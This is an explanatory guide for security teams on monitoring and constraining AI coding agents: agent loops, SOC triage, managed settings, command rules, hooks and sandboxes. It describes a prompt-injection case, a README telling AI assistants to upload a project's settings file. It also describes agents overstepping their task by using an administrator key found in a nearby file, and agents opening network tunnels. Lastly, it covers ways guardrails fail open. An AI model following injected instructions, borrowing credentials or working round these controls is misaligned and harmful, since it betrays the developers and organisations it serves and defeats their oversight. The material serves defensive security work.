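# Guardrails, Audit Logs and Security Monitoring for AI Coding Agents

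## What a coding agent does and what a security operations centre watches

An AI coding agent is a language model that does software tasks by reading files, running commands and calling other tools in a loop. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor. On a developer's own machine, the agent normally has the developer's permissions, so it can change, delete or send out whatever the developer can. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. SOCs developed their methods to deal with intruders, malicious software and the occasional dishonest employee. A coding agent is none of these, though it resembles each in some respects.

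Use of the agents has spread quickly. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 90% used a coding agent at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used one daily. JetBrains sells such tools, though it set regional quotas and reweighted the answers to match the world's developers. Other surveys give lower numbers. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) put daily use of AI agents at work at 37% in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025, but the question covered all kinds of work and the respondents included students and academics. In Stack Overflow's larger annual survey, nearly two-thirds of respondents used coding assistants or agents, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026). Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*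 (2026) cautions that respondents to that survey are self-selected, so they may not represent developers at large.

All of these figures count people rather than companies. The closest to a company figure is in a later JetBrains report, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised in *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). Two-thirds of developers said that most of the coders in their organisation use AI development tools, a category that includes more than agents. In small organisations, 54% said that more than 80% of their colleagues use these tools, compared with 37% in large organisations. On any of these figures, a company with a few dozen developers very probably has agents running on its machines, whether or not its security team has a list of them.

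### One task through the agent loop

When a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", the worked example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the model receives much more than that sentence. The program around the model, which Anthropic calls the harness, first assembles a longer text, the prompt. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the prompt at OpenAI contains general instructions, a description of each available tool, which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission, any standing instructions from the user or the project, the current folder and, at the end, the developer's request. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, meaning one action such as a shell command, a file edit or a query to an outside service. The request is only text that names a tool and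 its arguments, and the harness, not the model, carries out the action.

In Anthropic's example, the first request is to run the project's tests, and the harness checks permission before running them. A guardrail is any control that limits, checks or stops an agent's action before it takes effect, and this permission check is the most familiar one. An administrator or developer can write rules that approve a tool automatically or block it regardless of other settings. A rule can be as narrow as "commands that begin with npm" (npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript). If no rule covers the request, a person or, increasingly, a second model decides. A hook, which is a program that the agent software runs at a fixed moment such as before a command, can also record or decide on the action at this point.

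If a call is refused, the harness sends the model a rejection message instead of a result, and the task continues. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

If the answer is yes, the harness runs the tests, three of which fail, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. In the next round it requests an edit and then a second test run, in which all three pass. Its last response contains only a sentence for the developer and no tool call, which ends the loop. This job took a handful of tool calls. A larger one can take dozens, and Bolin mentions the possibility of hundreds before control returns to the user. Anthropic's development kit sets no default limit on rounds or spending.

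Appending is the important step in this cycle for security. When the agent reads a README file, the file's text becomes part of the next prompt. Codex labels messages with roles that indicate how much weight the model should give them, but text from a stranger's file still reaches the model in the same input as the developer's request. The prompt also keeps growing, and the harness eventually has to compress it into a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens.

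Many of the tools come from outside the harness. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools or data, such as access to a database or a browser, through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for such connections. The agent's restrictions may not cover these tools. Codex, for example, runs its own shell commands in a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a process can read, write and reach. According to Bolin, that sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own guardrails.

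### On a laptop, in a build pipeline, in a vendor's cloud

The loop is the same wherever the agent runs, but deployments differ in which machine executes the commands, which account the commands use and whether anyone is there to answer a question.

On a laptop, the agent has the same access as its user. Anthropic says Claude Code can run "any command you could run" in the terminal, including package managers, system utilities and the tools that publish code. The developer is at the computer and can interrupt the agent, and the company's security software is usually running on the same machine.

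A build pipeline automatically tests and packages code after each change. According to *13 million tool calls*, from the software company Elastic, Cursor's command-line agent can run in a pipeline without a screen or a user, and it triggers the same hooks as the desktop version. The agent then generally runs under the pipeline's account instead of a person's, and nobody is waiting to approve its actions. In the default mode of Anthropic's development kit, the harness refuses any call that no rule allows if the programmer hasn't supplied a way to ask for approval. Whoever sets up the pipeline must therefore decide in advance what the agent will need, and it is tempting to allow more than that.

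Agents in a vendor's cloud work on a copy of the code. Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages and that have no access to the developer's machine, so a mistake there cannot affect the files on that machine. Before the agent starts, a setup phase can use the network to install the software the project needs. The customer's SOC will normally have no sensor inside the vendor's container, so it depends on the activity logs the vendor chooses to export.

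### One alert through the SOC

An alert can also fire when no agent is involved, such as when a program on a developer's laptop downloads a script from the web and immediately runs it. Both attackers and some legitimate installers do this.

The first record of the event comes from EDR (endpoint detection and response), software on each computer that records processes and can block them or isolate the machine. It records which program started, its command line, the account it ran under, the time, and which program launched it. The record then goes to the SIEM (security information and event management system), where a SOC gathers logs and runs detection rules. Sign-in records, network logs and cloud service logs go there too. A detection rule is essentially a saved query. Elastic publishes one for this pattern, which finds commands that fetch something from the web and pass it straight to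 a shell. When a new record matches a rule, the SIEM raises an alert.

An analyst then triages the alert, which means deciding whether it deserves more time. The analyst checks whether the developer's job explains the command, whether the laptop has done the same thing before, and whether the web address has a bad reputation. In Elastic Security Labs' *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* (2026), Elastic's security team estimates that triage took 30 minutes an alert before it automated much of the work, and under three minutes afterwards. Elastic sells the software the team used for this automation.

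If the analyst cannot find a harmless explanation for the alert, they investigate. They build a timeline of what the script launched, which files it opened, where it connected and whether the same account has signed in from somewhere unusual. Often the quickest step is to ring the developer and ask. If the activity turns out to be harmful, the SOC contains it by cutting the laptop off from the network through the EDR software, stopping the process, suspending the account and replacing any passwords or keys the script could have read. Many SOCs automate the repetitive steps with SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, which runs scripted responses to alerts. A SOAR script might look up the web address, open a case and prepare the laptop's isolation for an analyst to confirm.

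The procedure is based on three assumptions: that an account represents a person, that intent can be inferred from behaviour, and that the person can say what happened.

### Why the two fit badly

When a coding agent runs the same download while repairing a test, the EDR record shows the developer's account, the developer's terminal and a command that a developer might well type. The agent works under the developer's account, inside processes that the developer launched. Elastic says that EDR cannot distinguish the agent's activity from the developer's. Its security team found that it had no record of what hundreds of developers' agents were doing, and went on to log more than 13 million tool calls.

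This is the attribution problem, which Elastic slightly overstates. EDR records which process started which, and sometimes the parent is plainly the agent. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes endpoint alerts that identify Codex as the source of unusual activity, and Elastic's own researchers describe "agent-parented" network tunnels. But an editor with a built-in agent may also host the developer's terminal, so the agent's commands and the developer's can descend from the same program. Even when the parent is certain, the record does not show who wanted the command run. The developer may have asked for it, the model may have chosen it unprompted, or the model may have followed an instruction in someone else's README.

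OpenAI similarly notes that ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, such as a process starting, a file changing or an attempted connection. To find out why, its security team uses Codex's own logs, which hold the developer's original request, the tool activity, the approval decisions and the results. A triage agent, a model that investigates an alert and reports to an analyst whether it needs escalation, reads these logs first. The team then sorts the cases into expected behaviour, benign mistakes and activity that warrants escalation. OpenAI gives no figures for how often this sorting is right, and it is describing its own product. Still, analysts need such logs because a developer they call about a command from forty minutes ago may not know whether the agent ran it.

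Agents also routinely do things that make an analyst suspicious. They install packages, fetch files from the web and read configuration files that contain passwords, because projects keep their connection settings there. Mika Ayenson, in an article summarised on Elastic Security Labs' *AI Security* page, discusses agents that opened tunnels from the internet to an administrative application on a local machine and set up LaunchAgents, the entries that make macOS start a program automatically. Ayenson argues that endpoint software must treat this behaviour as high severity even when it looks like improvised operations work and nobody has confirmed malware. That seems right, since the application is just as exposed whoever opened the tunnel. The drawback is that analysts receive more high-severity alerts that don't involve an attacker.

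Containment measures such as isolating the laptop or suspending the account stop the developer as well as the agent, because the SOC's tools identify both as the same user.

### Four causes of harm

The usual cause is a mistake in carrying out the right task. For example, the tests may need an empty database, and the agent may reset the one named in the settings file, which the whole team shares. Claude Code saves a snapshot of each file before editing it so that a developer can reverse a bad edit, but Anthropic notes that these snapshots don't cover databases, outside services or deployments. If the developer warned the agent at the start of a long session to leave the shared database alone, the summary may have omitted that warning.

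An agent can also go beyond its task by running a command that works as intended but that nobody authorised. For example, if tests fail because the agent's test account lacks a permission, the agent might use an administrator's key it finds in a nearby file. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, argues that the identity a company assigns to an agent covers only part of what it can access, since keys in settings files, logs and open command-line sessions let it act as someone else. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such keys, but the observation follows from how the loop works, because a model that is denied access usually looks for another way. The line between this and honest error is blurred, and often depends on whether the developer would have approved the action if asked.

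Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in a file, web page or tool result and that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, the agent might open a library's README to learn why a test fails and find an instruction for AI assistants to send the project's settings file to an outside address. If the agent complies, the logs show a developer's account uploading a file.

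A compromised tool or dependency can do harm without misleading the agent, because the hostile code runs by itself. Datadog Security Labs reports three malicious npm packages that installed hooks in Claude Code, so that the attackers' code ran whenever a developer reopened an affected project. Companies use the same hook mechanism to supervise agents. A malicious MCP server can do harm either way, by running its own code or by feeding the agent misleading text.

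A SOC was built to catch hostile code from outside, which often leaves a file or an address that a rule can match. It can also catch some prompt injection attacks, because any data the attacker steals has to go somewhere, and a rule about strange destinations may fire. But these attacks may involve no malware or stolen password, and the program doing the damage is one that the company installed on purpose.

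In principle, a SOC's remit includes honest errors and actions beyond the task, but in practice it mostly doesn't. McDaniel points out that the US cybersecurity agency CISA defines insider threat by access and includes unintentional harm, as do the standards institute NIST and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division. By those definitions, an agent with trusted access can be an insider threat without any malice. But McDaniel says that for decades companies shaped their security programmes around the vengeful or greedy employee. An agent that resets the wrong database has a valid password and works from the usual laptop, during office hours, with a command that the developers run every week, so its activity doesn't match rules written to detect theft.

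## From governing principles to settings that users cannot change

A company has to set limits in advance on what its coding agents may do, rather than wait for suspicious behaviour, because an agent that resets the wrong database looks like a developer at work. Several organisations have published principles for setting these limits, and they agree on the main points.

OpenAI's rule for running Codex on its own staff's machines is that the agent should be productive inside a bounded environment. Everyday low-risk actions should proceed without interruption, and higher-risk actions should stop for review. OpenAI also wants records that explain what the agent did and why. It gives no figures for how often actions stopped for review and does not say whether the stops caught anything.

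OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software risks, puts more weight on restraint in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). The risks it lists include agents misusing tools they are allowed to use and agents acting with more privilege than they should have. The old rule of least privilege gives an account only the access its job requires. OWASP adds "least agency", which means a company should give an agent only the autonomy its task requires. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that developers may never be able to fully remove prompt injection from systems built on language models, and should therefore limit the damage a misled model can do.

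NIST is more explicit about accountability. Its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, tells organisations to assign managers to accounts, apply least privilege and keep audit records. NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it asked for comments on a concept paper on identifying and authorising them. The catalogue binds US federal agencies but is voluntary for most private companies. The OWASP and UK texts are voluntary for them too, and OpenAI's principles bind nobody outside OpenAI.

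The person behind an agent's actions is easiest to identify when the agent runs on a laptop, because Claude Code's records normally include the account of the developer who started the session. Claude Tag, which people call on from a Slack channel, works under an identity that the whole organisation shares, and Anthropic warns companies not to rely on the user fields to identify who made a request. Companies therefore need to record a named owner for such an agent.

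### How a principle becomes a setting

No program can check "least privilege" directly, so an administrator has to express it through the settings that the agent software offers. OpenAI's published configuration keeps the agent in a bounded environment by listing the allowed sandbox modes and leaving out the mode with no sandbox. It keeps friction low with rules that let commands run without asking for approval if they only view code changes or inspect a server cluster. When a request would cross the sandbox boundary, Codex stops and sends it to an automatic reviewer, a model that approves or refuses the action in place of a person.

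Sensible defaults are not enough, because users can change them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with network access off and can write only to the current workspace, but a user can start it with approval prompts off, or with both the prompts and the sandbox off. A developer with a deadline has a reason to do so. An administrator can prevent this by setting a central list of permitted values. If a user chooses a value that isn't on the list, Codex switches to a permitted one and notifies the user.

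Codex's central policy treats omitted options differently depending on their type. A feature switch that the administrator leaves out stays unconstrained. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a permission profile as a named policy that combines rules about files with rules about network destinations, and recommends profiles for applying least privilege to local commands. Once an administrator lists the allowed profiles, OpenAI says, Codex denies all the others, including built-in ones that future versions add. Denying unlisted options is the better convention for anything dangerous, because the administrator doesn't have to predict what the vendor will add.

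The agent's own settings don't cover every security principle. Classmethod's *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise*, a practitioner's attempt to turn a security policy into configuration, puts the accounts of departing staff, data retention, spending and usage reviews in an organisation-wide layer. It puts permitted commands and files in a separate layer for each product. A company that checks only the agent's configuration file will miss the organisation-wide layer and could leave a former employee with a working login, which is a fairly basic failure of least privilege.

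### Codex: three channels and three similar files

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which Codex applies at each launch but which users can change during a session. The difference is easy to miss on disk. On a Linux machine, the folder /etc/codex can hold three files with similar names:

- requirements.toml holds the enforced limits.
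- managed_config.toml holds the defaults that return at the next launch.
- config.toml holds ordinary system-wide configuration, which ranks below the user's own file according to OpenAI's *Config basics*.

An administrator who writes a careful policy into the last of these has written a suggestion.

Codex gets its requirements from three sources. It fetches them from the cloud when a user signs in with ChatGPT on a Business or Enterprise plan. It also reads them from a local requirements file and from macOS managed preferences, which a company installs with MDM (mobile device management), the software that configures staff computers remotely. If the sources conflict, cloud requirements override managed preferences, which override the local file.

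Codex settles conflicts field by field. If the cloud policy sets only the allowed sandbox modes and the local file sets both sandbox modes and approval rules, the machine gets the cloud's sandbox modes and the local file's approval rules. OpenAI uses all three channels, which lets it keep a common baseline while testing different configurations on particular teams.

Administrators can set different requirements for different groups in the cloud channel. Here, however, Codex applies only the first group rule that matches a user and does not use later rules to fill in settings that the first leaves out, so the order of the rules determines which restrictions apply. If a developer belongs to two groups, and the first rule restricts the sandbox while the second restricts approvals, the developer gets only the sandbox restriction.

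Central command rules, which are set in the requirements, can force a prompt or forbid a command, but they can't allow a command. If central and local rules conflict, the stricter decision applies. Administrators can also require a hook. Codex enforces this requirement but does not deliver the hook's script, so the company has to install the script on each machine by other means.

The cloud channel also has a weak point at startup, when it can fail open. This means that work continues when the control breaks, whereas failing closed would stop the work. According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, Codex applies cloud requirements on a "best-effort basis" and continues without them if the machine has no valid saved copy and the download fails. A company can test this on the version it runs by cutting off the network on a fresh machine. It is safer to put the most important limits in the managed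 preferences or the local file, so that they are present before Codex contacts any server.

### Claude Code: one source, unless told otherwise

Claude Code also takes central policy from several places, which Anthropic's *Managed settings* ranks. Remote settings come first, whether from Anthropic's servers or from a gateway that the company hosts. Operating-system policies installed by MDM software or Windows administrators come second, and managed settings files in a system folder come third. Claude Code reads a user-editable part of the Windows registry last, and only when no administrator's policy is present.

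Claude Code ranks its policy sources much as Codex does, but by default it uses only the highest-ranked source that sets anything and ignores the rest, apart from a short list of exceptions. Suppose a security team has installed a file that blocks forty commands on every laptop, and a colleague later sets a default model for the whole company in Anthropic's web console. The console now counts as a higher-ranked policy source, so Claude Code drops all forty blocks, whereas Codex would have combined the two layers. The developer sees no warning, though Claude Code's status command shows which source was skipped.

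Anthropic has softened this in two ways. Claude Code reads certain restrictions, including the list of forbidden MCP servers and the locks on the sandbox's allowlists, from every administrator-controlled source. An administrator can also turn on merging in the highest-ranked source. This is risky because merging adds permissions from lower-ranked sources to the policy as well as restrictions. Anthropic advises it only where an administrator controls every source involved.

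Under any of these arrangements, a developer's own settings can't override a managed value, although for some options a stricter personal value still applies. Developers can add entries to a managed list of allowed commands unless the administrator also sets a lock that makes Claude Code ignore all rules except managed ones. A developer with administrator rights on the laptop can also edit the policy at its source, so companies can have their MDM software reinstall the file on a schedule.

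Claude Code guards against some typing errors in the policy file. If the file isn't valid JSON (the text format it uses), Claude Code refuses to start. If it can't read a list of forbidden actions, it withholds the permissions written beside that list, so the grants never apply without their limits. But some errors fail open. If the operating system denies Claude Code access to the policy file and no other source supplies a policy, sessions start without one. This can happen when an administrator makes the file readable only by the root account.

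### The company login

Much of this depends on which account the developer uses. OpenAI requires its staff to log in to Codex through ChatGPT and restricts that login to its own enterprise workspace, identified by a code in the configuration, so a personal subscription doesn't work. The login places the session under the workspace's controls and records its activity in the compliance logs that OpenAI offers to enterprise customers. It also determines whether the session receives the cloud requirements. OpenAI's *Codex manual* also lists login by API key, which works in the terminal and in editors and suits automated jobs, but a session started with a key has not gone through the workspace.

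The rule that forces a company login has to be on the machine before anyone logs in, because a rule sent from the company's cloud account reaches only people who have already used that account. Anthropic tells administrators to set the required organisation on the device. If the device has an MDM policy or a managed settings file, Claude Code takes the required organisation from there, even if the web console also names one.

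OpenAI's published example puts both login settings in config.toml, the ordinary configuration file, rather than in the requirements. If a company copies the example into each developer's own file, the developer can delete the settings. Delivering the same lines as managed defaults would at least restore them at each launch.

Accounts also differ on what logs a company login provides. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that pinning the workspace makes Codex activity available in its compliance logs. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*, from a security vendor, quotes OpenAI as saying that "Usage in local environments is not available" through the Compliance API. The two statements may date from different months or refer to different log products. An administrator can check this for their own company in a few minutes by running a local session and looking for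 it in the export.

### From a policy sentence to a record

Suppose the policy is that coding agents may not read files that hold production passwords, and that developers may not waive this rule. This policy reflects several of the principles above, and enforcing it in Claude Code takes three settings. The first is a deny rule that names the files. The second disables the mode that skips permission checks. The third makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from any source except the managed policy. The security team puts all three in a managed settings file and installs it on a test laptop. When the team asks the agent to read one of the files, Claude Code blocks the attempt.

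That establishes the rule on one machine. For the others, Claude Code can send an event called managed_settings_resolved as part of its telemetry, the records that software sends about its own activity. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sends the event when a session starts, when the managed settings change during a session, and when a policy problem prevents the program from starting, in which case the event includes the reason. Each event lists the managed sources that delivered a policy, highest priority first, and records whether Claude Code merged them or used only the first. In the forty-commands example, events from every laptop in the company would suddenly list the web console ahead of the file, and a security team could write an alert for that change.

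The source of a policy doesn't establish its content, since a laptop may hold last year's file. A further option adds a digest to the event, a short code that Claude Code calculates from the complete policy. Machines with the same digest run the same policy, so the team records the digest from the test laptop, where somebody has watched the refusal happen, and searches for sessions with a different one. The same option adds a censored copy of the settings, which lets an auditor see that a rule against reading exists but not which files it names. Anthropic leaves the digest off by default because an outsider could recover a short policy by hashing guesses and comparing the results.

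The digest shows that a session loaded the rule, but not that the rule ever caused a refusal, and Claude Code's record of each refusal doesn't name the rule responsible. For most audits, evidence that the policy was loaded plus one witnessed test is probably enough.

A more serious weakness is that the telemetry normally gets its configuration from the managed settings. A laptop that never received the policy will usually send no event, and neither will one with a version of Claude Code older than 2.1.274. These are the machines a security team most needs to find, and to find them it has to compare the events with a separate list, such as the EDR software's record of which computers have run Claude Code.

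An auditor may also ask who changed the policy. For settings from the web console, Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* describes an audit log that records the account and device used for each change, with references to the old and new values. For Codex, OpenAI's instructions rely more on people. After a company pushes a new profile, its users restart Codex and confirm that the startup summary shows the managed values. OpenAI also recommends periodically comparing local configuration with policy.

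### What central settings do not reach

Even within one vendor's products, the same policy doesn't apply to every kind of session. Cowork, in the table below, is a part of the Claude desktop app, and its sessions run on Claude Code.

| Where the session runs | Policy installed on the device | Settings from Anthropic's web console |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, editor or desktop Code tab on a developer's machine | Available | Available with an eligible company login |
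| Cloud session hosted by Anthropic | Not available | Available |
| Claude Tag, hosted by Anthropic | Not available | Not available |
| Cowork on the user's machine, default setup | Available | Not available |
| Cowork on Anthropic's remote machines | Not available | Not available |

A company that relies only on its MDM software has no managed policy in cloud sessions, and one that relies only on the console has none in Cowork. Claude Tag has its own administrator settings. Anthropic says that settings committed to a repository also reach cloud sessions. These are useful for shared habits, but anyone who can change the repository can change them. OpenAI lets administrators avoid part of the problem by giving local and cloud work separate permissions. According to its *ChatGPT Enterprise admin quickstart*, a member can be allowed to work locally but not to start cloud tasks. PromptArmor notes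 that local Codex is on by default for new enterprise customers, so a company that hasn't yet assessed it needs to switch it off.

Build pipelines are a less obvious gap. Anthropic records an API key from its developer console under a different organisation from the company's Claude subscription. A pipeline that authenticates with such a key therefore never receives the administrators' settings for Claude Code, even if nobody meant to evade them. Anthropic's remedy is to authenticate with a token from the subscription or put a settings file on the machine that runs the job. Sessions that reach Claude through another cloud provider, such as Amazon Bedrock, also miss these settings, but a company can run a gateway that delivers equivalent ones.

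On a new machine, Claude Code can run without the console's settings for a few seconds or more. When a developer first signs in, it waits up to five seconds for the settings, then opens the session while the download continues. If the download fails, the session ordinarily runs without them. An administrator can make Claude Code exit instead, but this option covers the first launch only if it is already installed on the device. With the option on, an outage at Anthropic stops everyone from working, which may be why it isn't the default.

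These settings are weaker on a computer the company doesn't manage. Anthropic calls its server-managed settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and says that users of unmanaged devices can get around them without administrator rights. If a developer uses a personal account on a home computer to work on company code, the company has neither control nor logs. Anthropic's tenant restrictions limit which organisations' accounts people can use on the company's own network, but they have no effect at home. The effective control in that case is to block unmanaged computers from downloading the company's repositories.

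Claude Code's managed settings apply only to Claude Code, not to other programs that use the same model. Other vendors have copied the pattern but use separate files. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)*, for its own coding agent, describes a file with the same name as Anthropic's in a different folder, and advises companies to deliver account and login controls through MDM because the file alone is easier to tamper with. A company with three approved agents therefore maintains three policies, each with its own terms, and none of them applies to a fourth agent that a developer installs without approval. Only tools outside the agents can find it. EDR software can report an unfamiliar program, and network logs can show traffic to a model provider the company has no contract with. Blocking every unlisted program would also work, but it would disrupt developers, who regularly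 run programs they have just written.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act sets logging and human oversight duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Providers must build these systems to record events automatically and to let people oversee and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk class covers listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. Writing software is not a listed use, so most coding tools fall outside these duties, even when they produce code for a bank or a hospital. If that code becomes part of a high-risk AI system, the duties apply to the finished system.

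According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The Act's high-risk employment category includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Agent logs show who asked for what, how often, and how much of the output was kept. A manager who has a model rank developers from these logs may be putting a high-risk system into use without realizing it, even though the coding agent that produced the logs is not high-risk.

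## Limits on files, commands, networks and credentials

Before a shell command requested by an agent runs, the agent software checks the command's text against rules and passes a description of it to any hooks the company has installed. While the command runs, a sandbox and a network proxy restrict what the process can reach. Rules and hooks can account for things an operating system can't, such as which database is in production. Their weakness is that they rely on a command's text to indicate what it will do.

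### Command rules

Two rules in OpenAI's published configuration let Codex run read-only commands. One lets it view and list pull requests (proposed code changes) with gh, GitHub's command-line tool. The other lets it run kubectl, which controls Kubernetes server clusters, with the subcommands get, describe or logs.

According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex compares a command with a pattern word by word, starting from the left. The GitHub pattern is "gh", then "pr", then either "view" or "list". The command "gh pr view 7888" matches, whatever options follow it. The command "gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888" doesn't match, because an option comes before "view", so the rule doesn't apply.

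A Codex rule can allow a command, prompt the developer or forbid the command. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision. Codex runs allowed commands without prompting and outside the sandbox. gh and kubectl need to run outside the sandbox because they contact a server, and the sandbox blocks network access by default.

Matching gets harder when an agent chains commands. Codex splits a simple chain and checks each part, so a rule that allows "git add" doesn't also allow a deletion that follows it. If a script uses more advanced shell features, Codex compares the whole script with the rules as one command. An allow rule for git then doesn't match, which is the cautious outcome. But a rule that forbids a command in the script may not match either, and the company then depends on the sandbox or an approval prompt.

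Even a rule that matches as intended can allow effects that aren't clear from the command's text. Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in objects called secrets, and "kubectl get" can print those as well as a list of servers. OpenAI's published rule doesn't distinguish between the two, so what the agent can read depends on the permissions of the developer's cluster account. Commands that run other code are worse, because a rule that allows "npm test" lets the agent run whatever the project's test script contains, and the agent may have just edited that script.

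Rules can also fail to match commands they should match. In *Codex CLI 0.119.0 on Windows* (2026), a user describes trying to allow routine git commands. The obvious pattern didn't work, nor did two that included the PowerShell program Codex uses to run commands on Windows. Only an exact full command worked. This is one person's result on one version, and the only consequence was some extra prompts. The same fault in a rule that forbids a command would be more serious, because nobody would see a prompt or an error. People who write rules can list commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks these when it loads the rules. A company should run such checks on every operating system its developers use.

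Developers add their own rules, often without realizing it. When a developer adds a command to the allow list from the Codex terminal, Codex saves the choice in the developer's rules file and skips the prompt in later sessions. Codex may also suggest a pattern when it asks to leave the sandbox, and OpenAI advises users to review the suggestion carefully. If a developer accepts a broad pattern in a hurry, it can stay in force for months.

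Anthropic draws a similar distinction between its own permission rules and a sandbox. Claude Code decides whether to allow a command before it runs, based on the command's text and sometimes a second model's judgement. The operating system enforces a sandbox on the running process, so the limit holds even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests. Text rules are convenient for deciding which commands should require approval, but they are too weak to be the only protection for a production password.

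### Blocking hooks

A rule can only compare words, whereas a hook is a program and can look things up, for example whether a database is in production. A blocking hook makes the agent wait for its decision. Cursor's *Hooks* sets out the exchange, which goes as follows when the agent wants to install a project's packages:

1. The model requests the command "npm install", and Cursor pauses before running it.
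2. Cursor starts the hook program and sends it a structured description of the action. This includes the tool, the full command, the working folder, the model, the conversation's identifier and the developer's email address if Cursor has it.
3. The hook returns allow, deny or ask. If it denies the command, it can include one message for the developer and another for the agent.
4. Cursor runs the command, blocks it or asks the developer to confirm.

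The hook can also change the command. In Cursor's example, it substitutes "npm ci", which installs exactly the package versions the project has recorded.

The ask response is the least dependable of the three. Cursor accepts it from preToolUse, the hook that runs before every kind of tool, but doesn't currently enforce it. In the Cursor forum thread *Support authoritative allow, deny, and ask verdicts from hooks*, the user ragnoroct complained that allow didn't override other permissions either. A reply confirmed an open bug and said that only deny took effect. A company that wants a person to confirm dangerous commands should therefore test that the confirmation prompt appears.

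Claude Code's hooks work in much the same way. In Anthropic's example, the agent requests a command that deletes a build folder. Claude Code checks that the request is for a shell command and that the command is a deletion, then starts the hook. The hook's script recognises the dangerous form of the command and returns a denial, so Claude Code blocks the call and gives the model the reason. A script that returns nothing does not approve the command, which still goes through the normal permission checks. Anthropic describes the filter that decides whether to start a hook as best-effort, and recommends permission rules for anything a company must always block.

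Hooks can also fail by crashing, timing out or returning unreadable output. Cursor fails open by default. It blocks the action if a hook exits with code 2, but runs it if the hook exits with any other error code. Claude Code also blocks on code 2 and, according to Anthropic, doesn't block on other error codes. Cursor has an option to fail closed, and recent versions of Claude Code have a similar one.

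Suppose a hook consults a company policy server, and the server goes down for an hour. If the hook fails open, agents keep working without the policy, probably without anyone noticing. If it fails closed, no agent in the company can run a command that the hook covers, which gives developers a reason to ask for its removal.

Elastic set the hooks on its developers' machines to fail open because they only record actions and approve all of them, so a bug would at worst leave a line out of a log. Its security team also found that Cursor never ran a hook script stored in a folder with a space in its path, and did not report an error. Such a fault leaves records missing if the hook only records actions, but if the hook is a guardrail, every command it should have stopped goes ahead.

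Companies can choose whether each hook fails open or closed. Cursor lets an administrator restrict a hook to commands that match a pattern. A company could set a hook that covers only production deployments to fail closed. If that hook broke, it would block deployments but not everyday tests.

Hooks also may not run everywhere. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes start in a read-only environment, where hooks don't run. The hook that checks calls to MCP servers isn't available in the cloud, so a company that relies on it on laptops needs another control for cloud sessions.

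### What a sandbox restricts

Rules and hooks no longer affect a command once it has started, but a sandbox still restricts the command and every process it launches. If "npm test" starts a script that starts a downloader, the downloader runs under the same restrictions.

Codex's sandbox blocks network access and confines writes to the workspace by default, but it lets commands read files almost anywhere. OpenAI also keeps a few folders inside the workspace read-only, including those that hold version-control data and Codex's configuration. Anthropic makes settings files, shell startup files and similar paths read-only in Claude Code, because a command that could edit them could grant itself permissions or add a hook that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox.

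Codex applies its sandbox by default, while Claude Code's sandbox is off until somebody turns it on, and then it covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and hooks and local MCP servers run with the developer's full access. An administrator who blocks a folder in the sandbox therefore also needs a permission rule that stops the built-in tools from reading it.

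Claude Code's sandbox can fail open as well. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless an administrator has set it to exit instead. By default, the agent can also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, but an administrator can turn these retries off.

### macOS, Linux and Windows

On macOS, Codex runs each command under Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing framework, with a profile that lists what the process may do. The operating system refuses everything else. On Linux, Codex and Claude Code both use a program called bubblewrap, which gives a process its own restricted view of the computer's files. Codex also uses seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which requests a process can make to the core of the operating system. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu's default security policy has prevented bubblewrap from working, so an administrator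 has to add an exception.

Windows was harder, as Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, recounts. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, developers on Windows had to approve nearly every command or let Codex run without restrictions. Wiesen considered three existing Windows features:

- AppContainer provides a real boundary, but it suits an app whose needs are known in advance, and an agent runs whatever tools the job requires.
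- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, which would cut the agent off from the developer's actual files and tools. Windows Home doesn't include it.
- Integrity levels rank how far Windows trusts a process. To use them, OpenAI would have had to mark the project folder as low-trust, which would have let every other low-trust process on the machine write there too.

The team built its own sandbox instead. The first version created an artificial identity that could write to the project folder and any other folders the user had approved. Codex launched commands so that Windows allowed each write only if both the developer and the artificial identity had permission. This worked for files and needed no administrator rights.

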